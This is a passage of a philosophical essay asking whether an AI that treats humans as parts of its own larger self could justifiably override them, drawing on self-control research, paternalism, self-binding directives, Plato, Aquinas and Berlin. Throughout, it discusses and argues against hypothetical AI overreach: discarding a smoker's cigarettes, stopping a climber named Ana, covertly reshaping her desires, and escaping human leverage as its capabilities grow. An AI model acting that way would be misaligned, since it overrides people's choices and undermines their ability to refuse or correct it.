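The arithmetic is easier with a much more impatient person. Suppose his k is 1 per day and he can choose between 50 now and 100 in two days. The 100 is worth 100/3, or 33.3, so he takes the 50. If he had decided five days earlier, the 50 would have been worth 8.3 and the 100 would have been worth 12.5, so he would have chosen to wait. His preference switches one day before the 50 becomes available.

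Now suppose he faces this choice every five days and believes he will repeat today's choice each time. He is then comparing two series of rewards, and can add up the present value of each.

| Choices in the series | Taking 50 every time | Waiting for 100 every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| 9 | 74.5 | 75.0 |

He still takes the 50 when the bundle has eight choices, but he waits when it has nine. By waiting today he loses 16.7 in present value, whether the bundle has eight choices or nine. Getting the larger reward instead of the 50 on seven later occasions is worth only 16.0 to him now, but on eight occasions it is worth 17.1. If he discounted at a constant daily rate, bundling would not change his choice, because every pair in the series would favour the same option.

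Ainslie describes willpower as this habit of treating the present choice as a test case for later ones. A smoker has little reason to refuse tonight's cigarette if he considers it alone, but much more if he thinks that smoking tonight means he will go on smoking. His craving self then refuses the cigarette for reasons that matter to it, and he needs no separate faculty to hold him back.

The arrangement is fragile, however. In the example, the present self would do best by taking the 50 today and having every later self wait, which is worth 91.7 to it. Each later self will have the same incentive when its turn comes. Ainslie compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A personal rule such as "no smoking on weekdays" works as a truce. Today's self can't punish tomorrow's self or be rewarded by it, so each keeps to the rule only because a breach would make the others less likely to keep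 to it. With nine choices, the person has to be about 97% sure that waiting today will secure the rest.

People therefore look for reasons why a particular lapse shouldn't count, such as a birthday. A credible excuse may keep the arrangement intact, but without one, a single lapse can end it. Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank punch that either did or didn't contain alcohol. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt a craving, and the alcohol itself made no difference. He reads Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to restart bargaining when a person has broken too many promises to believe a grand one.

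The evidence for bundling is encouraging but limited. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments that tried it, and three produced the predicted effect. In two of these, one group made a series of choices freely, a second was told that their first choice would probably predict the later ones, and a third had to make a single choice for the whole series. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was more patient still, so binding commitment worked better than the truce. Ainslie himself calls such experiments suggestive and the evidence from brain imaging rudimentary.

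If Ainslie is right, an AI that threw out the smoker's cigarettes would misunderstand the self-control it was copying. It would prevent tonight's lapse, but the smoker would learn nothing about whether he can rely on himself tomorrow. Ainslie thinks policy-makers make a related mistake when they assume an addict just needs an extra push. In his view, she needs to rebuild a relationship with her future selves, and nobody else can do that by force.

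### Listening to the parts

Internal Family Systems makes the bargaining explicit. In Kseib's (2021) interview *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, Schwartz says he began as a family therapist and tried his methods on 30 young people with bulimia and their families, but was disappointed by the results. When he asked his clients what kept them in the same cycles, they described parts of themselves that attacked them and other parts that reacted. He came to think of these parts as members of an inner family.

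Schwartz distinguishes three roles. Exiles carry the pain of old injuries. Managers try to keep those injuries from recurring, for instance by demanding perfect work. Firefighters numb the pain when the managers fail, often with drink or food. A therapist approaches the managers and firefighters first, since they are the protective parts. She finds out what they fear instead of telling them to stop, asks their permission before going near an exile, and agrees on a signal for when things are moving too fast. Once the exile has recovered, she asks the protector what it would rather do. If the smoker's craving turned out to be a firefighter, she would ask what it expected to happen if he quit.

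Schwartz recommends treating parts courteously partly because he thinks force fails. He blames many deaths from anorexia on treatment that sets the patient against the disorder, which he says makes the protective part fight back harder. The interview includes no data to support this serious claim.

*Basic Assumptions of the IFS Model*, an outline by the Center for Self Leadership, describes a calm and competent "Self" that everyone has and that should lead the parts. The parts give input but accept the Self's "ultimate decision making". An AI that modelled itself on this therapy would consult Ana sincerely and take her fears seriously, but it would make the decision itself.

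An AI that thought of Ana as a part might also treat her objections as feelings to explore instead of answering them. In *Trauma's New Look*, the journalist Jess McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz that she was sceptical of the therapy he founded. He asked her to focus on the scepticism, and she realised that the interview had turned into a therapy session. Similarly, if Ana wanted the AI to leave her alone, it could respond by patiently asking what her wish to climb was protecting her from.

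The therapy has a safeguard against this. When therapists use it with families, members agree to talk about their own parts and not to analyse each other's outside the session. They can follow that rule only if they know which parts belong to which person, and an AI that counts humans as part of itself might not make that distinction in the same way.

Evidence that the therapy works remains limited. InPsych's favourable overview, *Internal family systems therapy* (2022), cites a study in which 92% of patients no longer met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder a month after treatment, but this was a small pilot without a comparison group. *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It assigned 60 patients with the disorder to 16 weeks of either the therapy or a nature-based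 stress-reduction programme, with the same number of group and individual sessions. Patients who received the therapy attended more sessions and were more satisfied. Both groups improved substantially, and their symptoms did not differ significantly at the end. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that talking to parts adds anything to regular, sympathetic attention, though with 30 people in each group it could have missed a modest advantage.

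In *Internal Family Systems*, Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024) think the therapy has spread far beyond the evidence for it. They counted more than 45,000 therapists advertising it on one directory, but only three studies supporting it. They worry that urging people to split themselves into parts could harm those who already struggle to tell what is real. They also point out that treatment for severe trauma usually aims to bring separated parts together.

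Kaj Sotala, who also wrote the essay on preference fulfilment, tried to explain why such therapy might work without assuming that people have little people inside them. In a series of essays on multi-agent models of mind, begun on the forum LessWrong in 2019, he imagines designing a robot that has to learn from disasters it must not repeat. One subsystem would store what a disaster looked like. Others would watch for early signs of it, and an emergency subsystem would take control if the signs became strong enough. These correspond roughly to exiles, managers and firefighters, and none of them needs to be a person.

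Sotala combines this with a theory from neuroscience in which many brain processes compete to put information into a shared workspace. His subagents make bids for what to do next, and a subagent gains influence when its predictions turn out well. On this view, people procrastinate when a bid to work loses to a bid for something else that has more reliably brought relief. The remedy is usually to find out what the winning subagent predicts and show it evidence that it is mistaken, because suppressing it leaves the prediction in place. This would explain why listening to a subagent can help, without assuming that there is an inner Self with special wisdom. But the remedy works by correcting mistaken predictions, and Ana's love of rock faces isn't a mistaken prediction.

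### Who has the power to refuse

Bargaining models do not necessarily undermine the argument from self-control, even though they describe people as managing their desires by compromise. People compromise with a craving because it has a hold on their behaviour. A smoker's craving returns at ten every night, when he is tired and the shop is still open, and he is good at inventing excuses to give in. He lets himself smoke on Sundays because he has learned that trying to give up altogether fails. An AI that treated humans as people treat their desires would have the same reason to compromise only if humans had a similar hold on its behaviour.

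John Nash's standard model of bargaining, published in 1950, shows how much the outcome depends on such power. If two parties divide 10 units of some benefit, and each values every unit equally, each gets what it could have secured without an agreement, plus half of what is left. If neither can get anything alone, each gets 5. If the AI could secure 8 alone and Ana nothing, it gets 9 and she gets 1. If the AI could secure all 10 alone, it would gain nothing by negotiating.

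An included human might be in that last position. Morse's superintelligence wouldn't need Ana's hands to carry out its plans, whereas the smoker's better judgement has to work through the same hands that reach for the packet. In the dual-self model's terms, the superintelligence's cost of control would be close to zero. The mind Minsky describes can't switch off hunger, but an AI might be able to change what Ana wants, so that she no longer had anything to bargain for.

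Humans now have some leverage, because they can refuse to cooperate, complain publicly, pass laws and shut systems down. They could use it early to settle terms, just as the man at the bank decides how much cash to carry before he reaches the nightclub. But Shefrin and Thaler remark that almost any rule can be defeated with some effort. The AI would need less effort as it became more capable, so terms that rested only on human leverage would hold only until humans lost it.

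Ainslie's idea of the test case suggests a protection that depends less on Ana's power. An AI that deals with millions of people might see each override as a precedent. If it took away her climbing shoes, Ben and everyone else could conclude that it would do the same to them, and they would trust it and tell it less. That gives it a reason to leave her alone even when she can't resist. The reason holds only if other people find out and the AI needs their trust. The AI could also make the excuse that ruins personal rules, that this case is special and shouldn't count.

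Neither kind of protection gives her standing, which is a right to object and to have the objection count. The smoker allows himself a Sunday cigarette only because his craving is strong. If a pill removed the craving, he would give up the cigarette, and most people would congratulate him. An AI that had learned self-control from bargainers like him would have learned to respect whoever can make trouble for it. The therapist's habit of asking permission comes closer to granting standing, since she asks even parts that have long been shut away. But Schwartz also warns that neglected parts become more extreme, so it is hard to tell how far she asks because the parts are owed it and how far because it is prudent.

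### If the parts are not agents

One can object that these models show little about persons, because their inner agents aren't real. Fudenberg and Levine point out that their model can equally well describe a single self with two subsystems. They prove that, under their assumptions, the game between the selves has the same outcomes as one decision-maker's problem with an added cost of self-control. So the smoker's behaviour could not show that the model's two selves are separate agents. Ainslie's successive selves are one man at different times. Leaving aside difficult cases such as dissociative identity disorder, a craving has no memories or plans apart from those of the person who has it.

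This objection weakens both sides. If the doers are only a way of describing a man's preferences, then his success in managing them is no precedent for managing people, and his truces with himself are no evidence that self-control respects anyone. That leaves only the observation that he sometimes does what he thinks best and sometimes doesn't.

Suppose instead that Schwartz is right and the parts are something like people. Then premise 3 is doubtful, because a person who silenced one of them would owe it a justification even though it lived inside him. He might have been acting wrongly for years without knowing it. Either way, the permission people give themselves to fight their own desires doesn't extend to Ana, because it either depends on a craving not being a person or was never as broad as people assumed.

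An AI that learned from human writing might still extend that permission to Ana. People write about their desires as enemies or unruly children whether or not they believe the desires are actually agents. If the AI then classed Ana's wants among its own desires, it would apply to a real person the methods that people developed for desires they described figuratively as people.

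## Self-paternalism and its conditions

People sometimes ask others to override them. A smoker can give a friend his cigarettes and tell her not to return them that night, whatever he says. He will probably curse her that night and thank her in the morning. An AI that considered itself and the smoker parts of the same self might expect the same thanks for overriding him. It should expect them only if his reason for thanking the friend also applies to the AI.

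### Can anyone be paternalistic toward himself?

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three conditions for paternalism. One party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes the interference will promote the person's welfare, interests or values. The second condition covers more than acting against someone's will, because the person may not know about the interference. An AI that quietly kept mountains out of Ana's reading would meet this condition even if she never objected.

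The AI that throws out the smoker's cigarettes to protect his lungs meets all three conditions. The trade between Ana and Ben fails the third, so it isn't paternalism.

A man who locks up his cigarettes at noon and gives a friend the key restricts his later liberty for his own good, but he has consented. If that consent still counts at ten that night, the friend who keeps the key is only doing what he asked, and nobody is being paternalistic. If only his wishes at ten count, his earlier self is being paternalistic towards his later self, which is what critics of self-binding in psychiatry mean by "self-paternalism". An AI that accepted premise 3 would treat its own decision as the consent of the self it shares with the smoker, so it would reject the charge of paternalism whenever it overrode him.

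Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who think the ends themselves may be mistaken. Weak paternalism is enough to justify stopping a smoker who has resolved to quit. Stopping Ana from climbing requires strong paternalism, since she knows the risks and climbs anyway. People who bind themselves never need strong paternalism, because they choose both the end and the restraint.

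### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, the sorceress Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes.

The political theorist Jon Elster used this story to analyze self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The earlier act must set off a process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It must also be easier than the later act would have been without help, as throwing out cigarettes at noon is easier than refusing one at ten that night. Both decisions must belong to the same person. When an AI blocks the smoker's card, the AI makes the earlier decision and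 the smoker has to live with the later one, so by Elster's definition nobody has bound himself.

Elster had compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes, as if a nation were binding itself, but he took back part of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He came to think that constitutions often bind other people, because one faction or generation uses them to restrain its opponents or successors. Saying that the nation binds "itself" hides this. An AI that described its treatment of Ana as the larger self exercising restraint would likewise hide that it was restraining someone else.

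The order to tighten the ropes is unusual because it turns a protest into a reason to carry on. Ulysses could sensibly give it because he knew in advance what he would shout and why. An AI that followed the crew's example without having received such an order could not discover a mistake, because the harder Ana objected, the surer it would be that temptation was distorting her judgment.

### Which self to side with

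In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asks whom a friend or the law should help when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. He recalls a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what is coming and pleads with them not to do it, but afterwards he bears them no grudge.

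Schelling thinks bystanders have little trouble choosing in everyday cases. They hide the drunk man's car keys because they will have to explain themselves to him when he is sober. Schelling first thought Ahab was an easy case too, but then began to doubt it. It is easy to say you would want the iron when nobody is about to use it. He decided that being thanked afterwards "doesn't prove that you did right". He could not find a way to weigh an hour of agony against the years it would save, and concluded that he was simply taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live.

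An AI that relies on later approval to justify an override faces a difficulty, because the person who approves later may not speak for the person who was overridden. If a smoker is grateful at 70 that he never smoked after 40, the gratitude comes from the man who got the healthy lungs, and it is too late to ask the man who spent his evenings wanting a cigarette.

Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that the authentic self may be the one that plans ahead. Typically this self sets traps for the other, which thinks only about the present episode. The test favours the smoker at noon. It also favours the self that wants to climb, because Ana trains for months, studies the routes and saves up her holidays, even though the test might seem to favour an AI, which can plan further ahead than any human.

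The blog post *Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you* explains that outsiders often put a person's future interests ahead of his present ones, even when he isn't weak-willed, because they discount his future welfare less steeply than he does. An AI trained to plan over centuries, as Morse hopes, would barely discount the future and might find nearly everyone it looked after imprudent.

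Schelling wrote in 1982 that American law generally put a person's present wishes ahead of earlier ones. A man entering a weight-loss camp, for example, couldn't authorise the management to keep him there once he asked to leave. Although the law enforces promises to other people, "one may not contract with himself", for much the same reason Singer gave against duties to oneself. Schelling thought this left a gap and imagined ways to fill it, such as licence plates with which drivers could invite any police officer to test them for alcohol.

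Schelling also saw how such powers could go wrong. The wrong self might act first, as when Mr Hyde legally obliges Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. A man who had sworn off tobacco for life might learn that he was dying anyway and want to smoke. Schelling worried most that others would extort "voluntary" restrictions. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. An AI that controlled somebody's money and household would have many opportunities to make similar offers.

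### Imprudence as a wrong

Parfit gives a reason to side with the later self even when no one has asked for it. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes a boy who starts smoking, though he knows, and hardly cares, that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. The boy regards his future self rather as he regards other people. Parfit suggests that such great imprudence is morally wrong, much like inflicting the same suffering on someone else, and that others may prevent it, by coercion if necessary. An abstract for the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *DPhil Seminar* (2023) defends the related view that people may sometimes interfere with a person's rational will to protect his future self.

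If Parfit is right, the AI has a respectable case for throwing out the cigarettes. That case covers only great harm that people impose on their future selves for no good reason, and Ana has a reason to climb, since she loves it. Parfit's view can also count against self-binding. If people can wrong their later selves by smoking, they can presumably also wrong them with a rash vow that takes away decades of choices.

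### What happens when people bind themselves

Two trials with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, measured how many people accept a commitment device and how much it helps them. The earlier one, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), surveyed 1,777 current and former clients. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings goal they had set. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area.

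Of the 710 clients, 202 accepted, or 28%. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to get the offer than in the control group. This came to only 411 pesos, about $8, and the estimate was imprecise. When 110 of the date-based accounts matured, the clients chose to leave the money in 109 of them. This suggests that they approved of the lock, although some may just not have bothered to close their accounts, since half of all the accounts had never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

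Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered them an account in which they could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. The smoker then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back, and if he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% signed up, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

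At a surprise test a year after the start, with no money at stake, the smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9% to 15% had quit. That is a good result for a smoking treatment, but 66% of those who signed failed to quit. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* adds that nobody knows how much the deposits helped and how much the regular visits from the bank's collectors did.

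These trials show that binding helps some of the people who choose it, but 72% of the savers and 89% of the smokers turned it down. Some of the smokers who declined would surely have said that they wanted to quit. Wanting to quit is therefore different from wanting to be forced to quit, and the smoker whose AI cancels his cigarettes has expressed only the first wish.

Even people who sign a commitment contract may choose badly. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered people on low incomes a savings account that let them choose their instalments and the penalty for missing them. Average savings at the bank rose a lot, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they set penalties too small to keep them on track. Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found that about half of the people who took up a contract to go to the gym more also took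 up a contract to go less. Signing is therefore weak evidence that someone has a self-control problem and wants help with it.

An AI could probably help people avoid these failures by designing better contracts than they design for themselves, with penalties large enough to work. It would be a valuable adviser as long as people still chose whether to sign.

### Asking in advance for treatment

Psychiatry has a much more serious form of self-binding. During a manic or psychotic episode, a person may refuse treatment that he would want when well. A self-binding directive lets him agree beforehand to compulsory admission or treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that he signs the directive together with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances for which he wrote it.

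*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea. The researchers studied 565 written explanations, 82% of them from supporters. Nearly nine in ten of these supporters explained their view by saying that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that authorising staff to detain her "gives back the power to me".

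Of those who gave explanations, 12% rejected the idea. Some feared that their plans would go out of date, and others thought that what they wanted during an episode was still a valid wish. One wrote that "even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", with a right to make bad decisions. Only about 6% of the people on the list replied, and the question opened with the statement that "some people" thought the directives a good idea, so true support could be lower. But about a third of those who gave explanations had experienced compulsory detention, which means many of them knew what they were endorsing.

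The Netherlands has allowed these directives since 2008. Under the act published in Staatsblad (2006), the official gazette, the patient and a psychiatrist together describe the circumstances in which the directive should apply. If those circumstances arise and the patient refuses treatment, a court must authorise it. A newer law took effect in 2020. According to Slabbers's guide to it, *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, an independent psychiatrist must also confirm that the patient can judge his own interests when he signs. He can change or withdraw the directive later, whenever he is competent.

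Very few Dutch patients have completed a self-binding directive. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven who had, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of them saw the directive as a way to preserve the patient's autonomy. Their complaints were mainly practical. Courts could take longer to give permission than a crisis took to develop, and staff sometimes didn't know that a directive existed. One man was bitter because psychiatrists wouldn't give him the drug he had named. People who already have a directive are likely to favour the idea, so these interviews can't show what most patients think. They suggest that a patient who has written a rule resents others departing from it, even for medical reasons.

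*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) points out, however, that Dutch doctors can override a psychiatric patient's advance refusal of treatment if he poses a serious risk and meets the criteria for compulsory care. The directives that Dutch law designs specifically for psychiatry are requests for treatment, so the law is more willing to help a patient bind himself to treatment than to help him avoid it.

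### When the bound person no longer agrees

A patient who recovers from mania usually recovers the values with which he wrote his directive, but someone with advanced dementia doesn't. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher unrelated to Gerald, discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever met. She enjoyed reading mysteries, though she jumped around in the book, and painted the same picture again and again. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

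Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy required letting her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo could no longer form views about her critical interests, so her earlier views still governed. He granted that others might have good reasons to treat her anyway, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

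Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who had analysed psychiatric commitment contracts in the early 1980s, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed, and pointed out that someone who signs such a document may know little about living with dementia. People change their minds about illness once they have it, but Margo could no longer revise her instructions. Dresser also drew on Parfit's view of identity to ask whether the woman who signed had authority over the woman now enjoying her life with dementia.

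In a similar Dutch case from 2016, a doctor euthanized a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had earlier requested it in a written directive. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her down when she stirred during the procedure. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a directive when a patient can no longer express her will. Many people who accept tying Ulysses to the mast find this case much harder to accept.

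Dresser seems to have the stronger argument about Margo's pneumonia, though not about every advance directive. Ulysses will soon return to the standpoint from which he gave his order and remember why he gave it, but the happy Margo will never return to the standpoint from which she signed her directive. Margo did once hold that standpoint, whereas Ana has never held the AI's, so the AI's authority over Ana would be weaker than the directive's authority over Margo, which is already in doubt.

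### What acceptable self-binding has in common

| Arrangement | Who wrote the rule | What it restricts | When the person can change it | Who pays and who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses at the mast | Ulysses, on Circe's advice | Leaving the ship during the song | Before or after the song | Ulysses |
| Smoking deposit | The bank, but the smoker signs | Money he chooses to pay in | He can stop paying in, but can't withdraw for six months | The smoker |
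| Dutch directive | Patient and psychiatrist | Refusing treatment in the circumstances described | Whenever he is competent | The patient |
| Margo's document | Margo, before her dementia | Treatment for later illnesses | Never, once the dementia is advanced | Disputed |

Self-binding is easiest to accept when the rule is narrow and the person it binds wrote or adopted it, can revise it when calm, and both bears its burdens and gets its benefits.

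The AI in the smoker's household largely meets two of these conditions, since it restricts only his smoking and the lungs it protects are his. But he didn't write the rule. Whether the AI meets the remaining condition depends on how it responds to him at breakfast, when he has no craving. If he tells it then to restore his cigarettes and it does, he has lost one evening's smoking. If it attributes everything he says about tobacco to craving, it won't believe him even when he is calm.

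The AI does worse with Ana. It would be restricting climbing, which she has built much of her life around. She rejects its view calmly, both at her desk in January and at the foot of a cliff, so it can't attribute her refusal to a passing state. If it stops her from climbing, she at least benefits by not falling, though the AI also benefits, since it counts her survival as its own gain. If it takes from her to give to Ben, it fails this condition too.

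A very persuasive AI might talk Ana into signing a document that gives up climbing for good, and then claim to be enforcing her own rule. Dutch law guards against undue influence by having a psychiatrist with no part in the arrangement examine the patient when he signs. Ana would need a similar examiner, whom the AI had neither chosen nor coached.

### Why people are grateful

Much of this evidence would encourage an AI that expected approval for overruling people. Ahab forgave the sailors. Patients who have been through mania ask doctors to ignore what they say in the next episode, and one respondent to Gergel and colleagues' survey would be "mortified" if staff overruled her advance plans. People thank friends who hide their car keys. An AI that had learned from such cases might conclude that people don't mind being overruled as long as they do the overruling themselves. If it then believed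 it was Ana, it would see her protests as the kind people later laugh about.

But the patients are grateful because they made the plans themselves, choosing the circumstances in which the plans would apply and often the treatment and the hospital as well. In the Philippine trials, most people refused the same kind of restriction that others accepted, and they would probably not have been grateful if the bank had locked up their money anyway. An AI can sincerely believe that it is Ana without having any of her reasons for agreeing to a rule.

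A defender of the AI could reply that requiring authorship would rule out ordinary self-control too, since the smoker at ten is bound by a rule that the smoker at noon wrote. But the man at ten remembers writing it, can usually recall why, and will probably agree with it again tomorrow. Ana has no such link with the AI's decision and can only be told about it, as she could be told about a decision by her landlord.

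Ahab is a harder case for the view that authorship is what matters, because he never asked anyone to hold him down. If the sailors were right to do so, people may sometimes override a competent man who has given no prior instruction. They acted in an emergency, causing him an hour of pain to save him from death and give him years of life. They also knew they were overriding someone else, who could ask them to justify it the next day. An AI could do the same in such an emergency without counting Ahab as part of itself.

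## When the parts of a larger self are people

Unlike the sailors who held Ahab down, rulers and doctors have sometimes thought of the people in their charge as parts of themselves, and have drawn conclusions from this about what they could do to them. Their arguments show what happens when somebody applies premise 3, the claim that one needs no consent from one's own parts, to people.

### Ruling the appetites and ruling the city

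In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates finds something ridiculous in calling a man "master of himself", since the master would also be the servant. He explains that the soul has better and worse parts, and that a man is his own master when the better part controls the worse. Reason should rule, spirit (the source of anger and pride) should support it, and the appetites should obey. The ideal city has the same structure, with wise guardians at the top, soldiers who enforce their decisions, and farmers and craftsmen who accept them.

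In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates first argues from the city to the soul, because he thinks justice is easier to see in something large. Near the end, he argues from the soul to the city. He says that a man whose reason is too weak to govern his appetites should, for his own benefit, be the slave of someone whose reason is strong. It is best for a man to be ruled by his own wisdom, but being ruled by someone else's is better than having no wise ruler at all. An AI could use the same argument to justify throwing out a smoker's cigarettes.

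Plato softens this in two ways. Socrates says that parents govern their children only until they have set up a similar ruler in the child, and then let the child go free. An AI that followed this example would try to make itself unnecessary. Socrates also thinks that a city is temperate only if rulers and ruled agree about who should rule, but he proposes to secure this agreement partly with a myth, in which a god mixed gold into the rulers and iron or bronze into the workers. Schelling observed that people are bad at deceiving themselves, so a man could hardly win over his own appetites with a story he had made up. A ruler can deceive his subjects this way, which makes their agreement worth less.

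### The diseased limb

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defended execution by comparing people to parts of a whole. In the question of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *Homicide*, he argues that every part exists for the sake of the whole, so it is good to cut off a diseased limb if it is corrupting the rest of the body. He says each person is related to the community as a part to a whole, so if a man endangers the community and corrupts it by his sin, it is "praiseworthy and healthy" to kill him.

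Aquinas then considers the objection that killing a man is bad in itself. He replies that a sinner has fallen away from human dignity into something like the condition of a beast, and that others may then use him for their benefit. A man who keeps his dignity, on his view, exists for his own sake, and later in the same question Aquinas forbids killing the innocent under any circumstances. If being a part were enough to remove a man's claims, he could have replied that nobody needs to justify an amputation to the limb. His appeal to lost dignity is ugly, but his need for it suggests that he did not think the comparison with a limb could justify the killing by itself.

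Aquinas also restricts who may kill a criminal. A private citizen may not, even for the common good. Only a ruler responsible for the community may do so, and only after a public judgement, because a sinner does not differ in nature from anyone else. Amputating a limb requires no such judgement. When Aquinas discusses suicide, he adds that no one is a judge of himself, so a ruler who has done wrong may not put himself to death, though he may submit to the judgement of others. If an AI counted Ana, the climber, as part of itself and then ruled on whether she should climb, it would by its own reckoning be judging itself.

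Pius XII (1952) discussed the same principle in an address to specialists in diseases of the nervous system. He had in mind the trials after the Second World War, which documented how research centres took prisoners from concentration camps for medical experiments. He said the people responsible had simply accepted that the good of the individual must give way to the good of the community, and had acted on that belief.

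He did not give up the principle that a part exists for the whole, but he denied that it applies to people in a community. Anyone who invokes it must first show that he is dealing with a whole and its part, and he cannot use the principle itself to show this without arguing in a circle. A hand or an eye has no purpose outside the body. A community has only a unity of aim and action, and its members are people working together, so the state may make demands on what they do but may not dispose of their bodies. (Pius XII still accepted the death penalty, on the ground that a murderer has himself given up his right to live.)

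This is a good reply to an AI that starts from the fact that it counts Ana as part of itself. Classifying her that way does not make her related to the AI as a hand is to a body, and the AI would have to establish that relation before it could claim a body's authority over its parts. The reply clearly forbids taking her marrow to treat Ben, but whether it forbids stopping her from climbing is less clear, because climbing is an activity and Pius XII allowed the authorities to make demands on people's activities.

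He also denied that people have unlimited authority over themselves. He held that a patient uses his body but does not own it. The patient may lose a part of it to save the whole, but he may not accept a treatment that relieves his suffering by permanently taking away much of his freedom. If this is right, premise 3 overstates even what the smoker may do to himself. Many people will reject the underlying belief that nature has fixed the purposes for which people may use their bodies, but they can still see that Ana has a life outside the AI.

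### A self wider than the person

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin traced how an ideal of self-control could become an excuse for tyranny. He distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from interference, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a smoker who drives to a tobacconist before it closes, though she knows she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. Nobody is stopping her from going wherever she likes, but she doesn't feel in control of where she is going.

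In Berlin's account, the trouble starts when a person who thinks of freedom as self-mastery divides himself into a self that commands and a part it must bring "to heel". He comes to regard the commanding self as his real self, and then identifies it with something larger, such as a church, a race or a state, which is entitled to impose its will on its "recalcitrant" members. Its leaders can then claim that they aren't coercing anybody, because each member's real self has already chosen what they are making him do.

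Berlin accepted that coercion is sometimes justified, for instance to protect public health. He objected to the further claim that the people being coerced have agreed to it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. If the AI in the smoker's household told him that it understands his lungs better than he does, he could dispute this or say that his lungs are his own affair. If it told him that he had already decided to quit, because the AI is the wiser part of him, he would have to prove that the decision wasn't his.

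People may find this kind of rule comforting. In a 1962 television interview, printed on a Wolfson College web page about *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that someone who mainly wants to be self-governing may not mind how much he is controlled, so long as the control comes from his own nation, tribe or Church. Someone whom an AI counted as part of itself, and who felt at one with it, might accept a great deal of control from it for the same reason.

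Defenders of positive liberty deny that it has to end this way. According to *Taylor y Berlin sobre la cuestión de la libertad* (2007), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that liberals could accept positive liberty without accepting oppressive collectivism. Taylor argued in 1979 that a person can be mistaken about his own purposes, for instance because of fear or spite. But that doesn't mean any official is in a position to correct him, since people's purposes differ and there is no general technique for discovering them.

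In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) asks how a person came to have her desires, whatever their content. She is autonomous with respect to a desire if she was able to reflect on how it developed and did not resist that process, or would not have resisted had she thought about it. Her reflection must be unclouded and her judgement at least minimally rational. Christman imagines a woman whose upbringing taught her that wives must be subservient. She later moves to a society with many opportunities for women, but stays with an abusive husband who tells her she can leave whenever she wants. Christman thinks she is unfree because of how she acquired her values. Forcing her to leave would not make her freer in Christman's sense, though, because it would not change how she came to want what she wants.

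Suppose Ana learned to climb from an aunt, knows this and is glad of it. Her desire to climb passes Christman's test. If an AI had secretly steered her into disliking climbing, and she would have resisted if she had known, her dislike would fail the test even though nobody had stopped her from doing anything. A cleverer AI might also change her attitude to being steered, so that she no longer minded when she found out. Christman could answer that this change interfered with her ability to reflect, but that would be hard to prove if she seemed lucid.

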